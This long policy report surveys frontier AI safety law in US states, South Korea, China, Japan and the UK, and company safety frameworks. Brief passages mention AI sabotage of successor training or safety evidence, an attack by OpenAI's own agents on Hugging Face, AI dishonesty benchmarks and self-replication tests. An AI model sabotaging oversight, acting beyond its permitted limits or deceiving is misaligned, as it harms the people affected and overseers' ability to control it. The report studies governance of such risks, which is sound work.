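In California, only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a much smaller share. The total could grow if a court counted each document or each day as a separate violation, but the Legislature didn't define how to count violations.

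The Act makes a company's framework public, so a watchdog group, competitor or journalist can compare it with the system card for the company's latest model and accuse the company of a breach. They can't take the accusation to court themselves, so a penalty depends on whether the Attorney General agrees and thinks the case worth bringing. The Act contains nothing like the European Commission's power to evaluate a model or order it off the market.

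### What New York adds

Soon after the governor signed the RAISE Act, New York's legislature replaced its provisions with ones that closely resemble SB 53. The replacement became law on 27 March 2026, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex (2026).

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same ten topics as California's law, but it requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" them. A company could satisfy both states with one sufficiently detailed framework. How much detail is enough will depend on a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers.

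The office can write rules to implement the Act. It can also consider further reporting or publication requirements if it decides that they would promote safety and transparency. The Act's examples are providing information after an incident and submitting frameworks to the office. This authority may be New York's most important addition. The two states' laws are very similar now, but New York's requirements could grow without a vote in the legislature, and a company that had built its process around California's law would then have to change it.

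New York also has a form of registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and three contact people. A privately held company must name everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or held one in the previous five years, while the threshold for a publicly traded company is 50%.

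The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes ownership. Operating without one costs $1,000 a day, a small amount for a frontier developer. Filing the statement is much closer to registering a business than to licensing a drug, because the office doesn't judge whether a model is safe when it accepts a statement.

New York is stricter than California on one procedural point, because its office must agree to any alternative to quarterly summaries of internal risk. But unlike California's law, RAISE has no whistleblower section, so an employee in New York would have to look to other laws for protection.

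### How the Illinois audit works

Illinois was the third state to pass such a law and the first to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, their paper, dates the signing to 6 July 2026, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) dates it to 7 July.

Much of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) resembles the California and New York laws. Illinois requires a disclosure statement like New York's, starting in January 2027 and renewed annually. Large developers must provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, which should make it easier to compare companies. The text the Senate passed includes whistleblower protections like California's, but without the special rule on the burden of proof.

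Large frontier developers must hire a third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. The law sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. Audits of company accounts work in much the same way, and Illinois hasn't removed their well-known weakness, which is that an auditor hoping to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

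The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking. These precautions make sense for material that could help someone steal a model or build a weapon, but they could also make it hard for the auditor to document its reasoning. The law leaves the developer and the auditor to resolve this themselves.

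The auditor checks compliance with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency. That means checking whether the framework covers the ten topics, whether the company follows it, whether the transparency reports contain the required information, and whether the company has sent its summaries of internal risk. The required audit doesn't cover the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents because that deadline is in a separate section, but the auditor would see whether the company follows its own incident response plan.

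The law does not require the auditor to test a model or judge whether the company's thresholds are sensible. A developer that faithfully follows a weak framework should therefore pass, and could get a better report than one that breaks a promise in a more ambitious framework.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have had such standards for decades, but those for AI safety are at an early stage. The first auditors will have to decide how many decisions to sample and what evidence shows that a safety team really had the authority to delay a release, so two auditors could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same company.

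At the end, the auditor signs a report that covers:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge have real power;
- who carried out the audit, how they did it and what they reviewed;
- any conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them.

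Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send a redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act still lets the developer keep its redactions. The developer must retain the unredacted version for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years.

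A critical audit report may help the Attorney General find a violation, though it isn't one in itself. A large developer that departs from its framework can be fined up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations, and the same limits apply if it doesn't have the audit done. Publication may have a stronger effect than the fines, because investors and large customers will be able to read that a company didn't do what it promised.

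### California's two laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, about the people who perform such audits. Neither law requires developers to have an audit.

SB 813 (GovBuddy, 2026) creates an official status for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing the risks of an AI system or model. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must decide how organisations apply, what criteria they must meet and when they can lose the status. The criteria must cover technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company being assessed. As in Illinois, the company can pay the assessor as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

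These organisations could do what the Illinois audit leaves out, because they must have expertise in the risks themselves. But SB 813 explicitly does not require anyone to hire one to develop or operate an AI model in California. Before the bill passed, the office of its sponsor, State Senator Jerry McNerney, described the scheme as voluntary. The California State Senate's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* quotes him as saying that California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so".

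SB 813 gives developers one incentive to get an audit. If someone sues a developer over harm from a model, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. That could persuade a cautious legal department to pay for an audit. It could equally deter the department, because a critical audit would be just as relevant.

AB 1405 covers the registration and conduct of AI auditors. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must set up a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. SB 813 uses that term for an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a voluntary check of whether a developer follows SB 53 would be a typical example.

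Registered auditors must stay independent. They may not look for a job with a company while auditing it, or accept an audit if a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Members of the public can report misconduct through the registry, and the agency can remove an auditor or refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of these rules under certain conditions because they already have a regulator.

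Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told the news service MLex (2026) that the two laws lay the groundwork for future audit requirements. The timetable makes that plausible, because California's criteria for verification organisations are due on the day the Illinois audit duty begins, and Illinois has no official list of qualified auditors. A firm approved by California could cite that approval as evidence of its competence to a developer that needs an Illinois audit, though Illinois law does not require the developer to choose it.

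## What do other governments require?

South Korea and China have binding rules for companies that offer general-purpose models, while Japan and the United Kingdom depend mostly on cooperation. South Korea's law, like those of the EU and the US states, uses training compute to select models and requires their developers to manage severe risks. China's rules are stricter about release because providers must first pass an assessment, though it mostly covers content.

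### South Korea's safety duty

South Korea's AI Basic Act and the decree that implements it took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of the Act promotes the industry. According to ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"* (2026), Kim Kyung-man, the official who presented it to journalists, said that about 80% or more of its provisions serve that purpose. The duty that concerns frontier developers is in Article 32. It applies only if an AI meets all three of these conditions, which the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, also lists:

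- its training used at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it uses state-of-the-art technology;
- it could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights.

Article 32 uses the same compute figure as the US state laws but has no revenue test, so it could cover a well-funded start-up to which most of California's duties would not apply. Its coverage is also less predictable, because a company can count its compute but has to guess how officials will judge the other two conditions.

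The company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life cycle. It must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. As in the EU, the results are mainly for a regulator rather than the public.

Officials described these duties as a world first, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). They were the first from a national government, but the EU and California already had such duties in force.

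The government also said that the duty was a precaution for later models. Kim told journalists that no AI in South Korea or abroad met the criteria yet, and Kyunghyang Shinmun's *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’* reports the same. It was already doubtful that no model met the compute threshold, and it is more doubtful now. New York's law uses the same threshold, though it also counts models still in training, and 김 (2026) reported in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* that by November New York had begun to register the companies it covers. The Korean government could still argue that a model above the threshold fails one of the other conditions, but that would be hard to maintain for a leading model that hundreds of millions of people use.

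South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT has tried to make its rules compatible with foreign ones, and a draft of its safety guidelines referred to EU and US standards for that purpose, according to the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee's summary, *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025). The guidelines also give developers several ways to measure training compute, which Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* lists as a theoretical estimate, a statistical method and hardware logs. A developer near the threshold could fall above or below it depending on the method.

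### The details South Korea had yet to settle

The Act leaves the method of compliance to a ministerial notice, which would be binding, unlike the guidelines. The ministry was consulting on a draft in August 2026. A ministry study group had been reviewing the Act since March, including whether compute is still the right threshold. BSA (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, asked the ministry to wait, arguing that companies might build a process for rules that would soon change. But the grace period on fines could end in January 2027, and if the notice were delayed, companies would then have only the non-binding guidelines on how to comply.

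One of BSA's objections concerns companies that modify someone else's model. Under the draft, a company whose "substantial modification" brings an AI within Article 32 takes on all of its duties, and fine-tuning counts towards the compute total. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and a customer fine-tunes it with another 1.5 × 10^25. The total is:

9 × 10^25 + 1.5 × 10^25 = 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP

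If the model meets the other conditions, the customer could then have to produce a risk assessment that covers the original training, which another company did and the customer may know little about. The original developer would have no duties under Article 32, because its own model stayed below the threshold. In the EU, the same customer would probably not become a provider, since it used only a sixth of the original compute and the Commission's rough threshold is a third. The Korean result is uncertain because the draft doesn't define "substantial modification" and lets companies leave out computation that didn't materially improve performance. Few customers fine-tune on this scale, but BSA reasonably warns that the duty could fall on the company least able to carry it out.

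BSA also thinks the draft defines incidents too broadly. Under the draft, an incident occurs when a "risk" materialises, and risks include any possible violation of fundamental rights. Those rights range from privacy to the choice of an occupation in the Korean constitution, so a company might have to report fairly minor errors. BSA warns that this could tempt companies to assess fewer risks, which would defeat the purpose of the law.

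The draft would require a company to report an incident within 24 hours of learning of it. Counting from that report, the company would have seven days to describe its first response and 15 days to submit the results of its handling. BSA says these deadlines are out of line with the EU's, but the EU deadlines it cites come from Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems. The Code of Practice sets separate deadlines for systemic-risk models, the shortest of which is two days.

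### Fines and foreign companies in South Korea

The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Kyunghyang Shinmun describes it as the penalty for breaking the Act's duties, but it doesn't seem to apply directly to a failure to manage risk. Bae, Kim & Lee mention fines for failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and disobeying a corrective order. According to Chambers' legal guide *A New Era for AI*, the ministry can investigate whether a company has carried out its safety measures and order it to stop or correct a violation.

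If a developer has no plan for safety incidents, the Korean ministry would first have to investigate and order it to write one. A developer that then complied would probably not be fined. California can fine a large developer for the breach itself, and its maximum fine is about 50 times Korea's. An order to suspend a service would hurt a company much more than the Korean fine.

The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year, lasting until 22 January 2027 at the earliest. During this period, officials will generally not investigate or fine companies, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths or human-rights violations. The government does not seem eager to get stricter. In September 2026 the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that South Korea had no room to slow down and that AI needed responsible development more than a slower pace, according to Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전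 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다”* (2026). At the time, his ministry was revising its guidelines on "high-impact AI", a separate category for uses such as medical devices and loan decisions.

The decree has already changed once, on 20 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. A month later, BSA still gave the compute threshold as 10^26, so the threshold was unchanged. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) summarises the proposed changes, which covered matters such as public procurement and help for people who have trouble using AI services.

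A foreign company without an address or office in South Korea may need a domestic representative. The International Trade Administration says this applies if the company meets any one of these thresholds:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
- an average of at least one million users a day in South Korea over the last three months of the year.

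The requirement to appoint a representative in the country can also apply to a company that the ministry has fined for ignoring a suspension or corrective order. The representative submits the results of the company's safety measures, and the company is liable if the representative fails to do its job. Appointing one is a modest extra cost for a large American developer. A small foreign laboratory that only publishes model weights for others to download might meet none of the thresholds. If its model met the conditions in Article 32, the laboratory would then appear to owe the safety duties but have no one in the country whom the ministry could hold to them.

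### What is binding in China

China's main binding rule for general-purpose models is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which its internet regulator issued in 2023. Providers must register any generative model that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and the model must pass a security assessment before release (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). These requirements could plausibly cover most chatbots open to the Chinese public.

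China requires providers to get approval before releasing a model, so the state can keep it off the market before it does any harm. Neither the EU nor any of the three US states requires such approval.

The assessment has different criteria, though. A provider must show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects individual rights, is fair in commercial settings and is adequately transparent and reliable. A national standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, turns these aims into tests across 31 categories of risk. The standard is officially only a recommendation, but it sets out concrete criteria for the compulsory assessment, so a provider that ignored it would probably find it harder to pass.

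Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's current rules mainly address content and security and do little to prevent catastrophes. A model could apparently meet these rules without anyone testing whether it helps people make biological weapons. An American developer's tests for weapons risks would be little evidence that its model meets China's content rules. The two sets of tests overlap so little that accepting each other's results would save companies hardly any work.

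China's other binding rules cover the labelling of AI-generated content and, since July 2026, services that imitate human interaction. They regulate what users encounter and mostly do not address severe risks from the underlying model. The Cybersecurity Law comes closest to addressing frontier risk. Amendments from October 2025 added language on monitoring and assessing AI risks and on security oversight, but the detail on catastrophic risk is in the country's voluntary documents.

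### What is voluntary in China

The Chinese government takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously, at least in its official documents. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national cybersecurity standards committee and the national computer emergency response team updated in September 2025, covers weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control. The framework is guidance, so a company can't be punished for ignoring it.

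The standards committee also issued non-binding emergency guidelines that month. They sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and recommend that providers automatically monitor a model's inputs and outputs.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed commitments to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. A state-backed industry alliance organised the signing. Five more companies joined in July 2025, when the commitments were updated to call for stronger assessment of misuse in "frontier fields". DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and for help with cyberattacks, but it did not publish the results, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the tests were.

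The document most like a Western company's safety framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (July 2025), which the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise. It has "yellow lines", at which a developer should add safeguards and oversight, and "red lines", which can mean halting release or further development. One red line is lowering the barriers to obtaining and spreading harmful biological agents, and developers are supposed to check for this with specific benchmarks. The laboratory offers the framework as a model for other developers to adopt.

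Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require such frameworks, as well as tests for catastrophic risks. They argue that frameworks would fit the first two phases of China's emergency response system, prevention and monitoring. They also see "emerging global convergence" around safety frameworks. That fairly describes what experts in China, Europe and the United States recommend, but the law has converged less, because the EU's Code and the state laws give frameworks some legal force and China's rules do not.

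A foreign company that wanted to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public would have to register it and meet the same content requirements as a domestic provider, which few American companies would find attractive. Publishing model weights is different because the registration rule is aimed at services for the public. If a Chinese start-up built a public chatbot on weights that a foreign laboratory had put online, the start-up would be offering the service and would presumably have to get it through the assessment. The foreign laboratory would have little to do with the Chinese regulator, even if its model had dangerous capabilities that the assessment was not designed to find.

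### Japan and the United Kingdom

Japan passed a law to promote AI in 2025. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes it as relying on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, with no penalties for private companies. A developer that refused a request would not be fined, but it would risk bad publicity and a worse relationship with the government.

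The United Kingdom had passed no statute on frontier models by the autumn of 2026. It relies on existing regulators for particular sectors. A financial regulator can act if a bank uses a chatbot carelessly, for example, but no regulator is specifically responsible for the safety of the underlying model. The government's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. Companies may be more open with testers who cannot fine them, but they can also refuse access, or withdraw it if the results are embarrassing, because the institute has no legal power to require it.

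These policies can still be useful despite their weak sanctions. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that voluntary guidance can explain good practice in more detail than a statute does. But they compared governments' written policies and did not measure how companies responded, so their work can't show whether a Japanese request changes a developer's behaviour less than a Korean order would. A developer that wants one safety process for every market can easily accommodate Japan and the UK because neither imposes a conflicting legal duty.

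More countries may soon impose duties. 김 reports that Australia is moving to require risk assessment and incident reporting by law, though this was still a proposal in November 2026. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a largely Chinese writing group, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The countries were not a representative sample, so the figure is weak evidence about the world as a whole.

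| Instrument | Binding? | Who it covers | Main duty | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: AI Basic Act, Article 32 | Yes | Companies whose AI used at least 10^26 FLOP and meets the two other conditions | Manage risks, respond to incidents and submit the results | Corrective order; up to 30 million won for ignoring it |
| South Korea: domestic representative | Yes | Foreign companies with no Korean office that meet a size threshold | Appoint a representative | Up to 30 million won |
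| China: Interim Measures | Yes | Providers of public generative AI that can influence opinion | Register and pass a security assessment | No lawful release without them |
| China: AI Safety Governance Framework | No | Developers and users of AI in general | Follow guidance on risks, including loss of control | None |
| China: industry commitments | No | Companies that signed | Test models before and after release | None |
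| Japan: 2025 AI law | Yes, but without penalties for companies | Companies generally | Respond to guidance and requests for information | Publicity |
| UK: AI Security Institute testing | No | Developers that agree to take part | Give testers access to models | None |

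## What do companies promise in their own safety frameworks?

The EU's Code of Practice and the US state laws let companies set the thresholds for dangerous models, so a lot depends on each developer's framework. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop if its safeguards fell short, and OpenAI reached a level at which its framework calls for a halt.

### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It has four thresholds:

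- a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as science undergraduates, to make and use chemical or biological weapons;
- a model can replace the world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind, with consequences as bad as COVID-19 or worse;
- people rely so heavily on AI systems, and give them so much access, that the systems could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely;
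- AI can do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or has doubled the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic expects the sabotage threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or evidence about their safety.

The doubling test is harder to apply than it sounds. Anthropic means two years' progress in one year. In its example, developers normally triple their computing power and triple the efficiency of their algorithms each year, a ninefold gain. Two such years in one would give:

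9 × 9 = 81

So the pace has doubled when the yearly gain reaches 81-fold, not 18-fold. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July, when it decided that the test isn't met if AI makes progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace stays level or falls. AI could therefore do a large share of the research without meeting it.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy required a specific list of safeguards once a model crossed a threshold. The current policy instead sets out what Anthropic plans to do itself and, in a separate column, what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two can differ widely. For the new-weapons threshold, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, over a wider range of uses. It recommends that the industry have security strong enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal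 a model, probably near the fourth of five levels defined by the think tank RAND.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the models it has released and on in-house models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier ones. If it finds between reports that it has such an in-house model, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. California requires only confidential summaries of risk from internal use, so the voluntary policy gives the public more information about that risk than the law does.

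Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are already dangerous, the board must also approve, as must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints directors. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic publishes each new version by the day it takes effect. The policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

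### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels, "High", at which a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical", at which it could open new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's threshold is far lower, at 50 people or $1 billion.

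OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model rated High. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must also have them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, described the new version as focusing more sharply on the most important risks and setting stronger requirements for reducing them. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company, but objected that the text isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. A company that is 60% sure of a safeguard and one that is 99% sure could both claim to have complied.

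The new version also dropped persuasion as a tracked category because, OpenAI said, persuasion risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz rejected that reason in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, pointing out that the old Critical level described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests.

A further clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. OpenAI had this exception for competition ten months before Anthropic rewrote its framework.

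### Google DeepMind and the other companies

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, defines Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without added safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company sets its test alerts low enough that they should go off before a model reaches one of these levels. It then reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before release. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also requires this review before large-scale internal use.

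| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
| Levels | Four thresholds | High and Critical in each category | Critical Capability Levels for each risk |
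| What a level triggers | Planned safeguards and analysis in a public report | Safeguards before release; at Critical, during development too | Security measures, safeguards and a safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust | Company leadership | Company governance bodies |
| Who can change the text | Board, after consulting the trust | The company | The company |

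The other large developers published shorter frameworks in 2025. Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" level and not to release one at its "high" level. Microsoft and Amazon covered similar risks, with Microsoft adding advanced autonomy and Amazon adding automated AI research.

xAI did something unusual in August 2025 and tied release to benchmark scores. It undertook, for example, to keep a model's rate of dishonest answers on one test below half. Outsiders can check a number like that, which is rare in these documents, though a model that lies 49% of the time would pass.

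### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 ended that commitment on 24 February 2026. In the accompanying post, Anthropic (2026) said it was keeping what had worked and making its decisions more transparent.

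Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses because its safeguards aren't ready while others carry on with weaker ones, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. The one that paused will also lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models, so the world could end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

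Every developer can use the same argument, which is its main weakness. If each company continues because it expects the others to, none stops, even if all of them would prefer a general pause. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, and its partial answer is a set of promises that depend on what rivals do:

- if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead;
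- if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does;
- if a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" means the model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help a graduate make a biological weapon, but hasn't crossed that threshold, triggers neither of the promises to delay. Anthropic must also know a good deal about its competitors before either promise applies, and it admits that it often won't.

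*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, cautiously supported Anthropic. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It valued the new reports, although they still depend largely on self-reporting, and worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

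GovAI makes a good point about honesty, but a promise to stop is worth something only when stopping is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it had been tested in that situation. The new policy makes it easier to see what risks the company is taking, but harder to show that it has broken its word by taking them.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general releases of new advanced models and moved the start of its next model's training from November to January. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, he described the six-week training delay as proactive and not a response to a particular danger. The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called such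 measures first steps that he hoped to formalise over time, but until that happens Anthropic can end them at any time.

### What OpenAI did when Astra reached Critical

In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical cyber level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. At that level, OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text didn't say what those would be, so the company had to work them out once it had a model that might need them.

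On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on test results and expert assessments. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet strengthened controls.

By then OpenAI was also dealing with its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, cited both events as reasons to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. Axios reported the same day that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules. For two weeks, OpenAI had paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment, and it kept its largest planned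 training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical cyber level, and OpenAI began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full capabilities.

OpenAI took the warning seriously and disclosed it before the company was certain. It is less clear whether OpenAI did what the framework required, because it paused only some of the work, and "further development" could mean work on Astra alone or on any model as capable. The company also had less than four weeks between its first warning and the release to settle on safeguards for a level it had never reached before. OpenAI wrote the standard, decided that it had met it and approved the release, and the framework did not require anyone outside the company to agree.

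### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a second framework for legal compliance, alongside their voluntary one. Anthropic published its *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect. It covers cyberattacks, sabotage, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, and a footnote leaves statutory definitions such as California's to the compliance documents.

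OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*. It has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four risks that the EU's Code requires every signatory to assess. It also has chapters on incident reporting, model reports, outside experts and changes to the framework itself. OpenAI (2026) explained that the new framework applies relevant parts of its older Preparedness Framework to legal requirements, including those of California and the Code, and that the older framework also contains internal practices that go beyond the law.

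The companies' compliance frameworks cover more risks than their voluntary ones. OpenAI restored manipulation in its compliance framework a year after dropping persuasion from its voluntary one. Anthropic's compliance framework includes cyberattack, which has no threshold of its own in the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. But the commitments that would be hardest to keep, such as Anthropic's promises to delay and OpenAI's promise to halt at Critical, are in the voluntary documents. A regulator that can enforce only the compliance framework may be unable to hold the companies to them.

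OpenAI's document is also limited evidence that alignment across jurisdictions is possible. The company used one text to describe its practices for regulators in California and the EU, even though the two ask for different reports on each model.

### How good the frameworks are, and whether companies follow them

In the most detailed assessment of these frameworks, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they organise responsibility for them. Scores were low, ranging from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 52%.

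The researchers found that companies generally failed to quantify how much risk they would tolerate, to name the capability level at which they would pause development, or to look systematically for unknown risks. The comparison with other industries is demanding, perhaps unfairly, because an aircraft maker has decades of accident data and an AI developer has very little. The 52% figure is more informative because it depends only on things that at least one AI company already does. The study predates Anthropic's rewrite and both of the 2026 episodes, and it graded what companies wrote rather than what they did.

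It is harder to study what companies do than what they promise. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues used only the companies' own disclosures to score 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. The average for the security of model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on that promise.

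A zero here means that a company published no evidence. Companies may have good reasons not to describe their defences in public, so the security score is probably too pessimistic. Outsiders who check safety promises using only public documents can't tell whether a company that says nothing about its defences protects its models well or not at all.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies more broadly in its *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts judged eight companies on 35 indicators, including frameworks, current harms and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including xAI and Meta, were in the D range. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses humans. These grades are expert opinions, and another panel could weigh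 the indicators differently.

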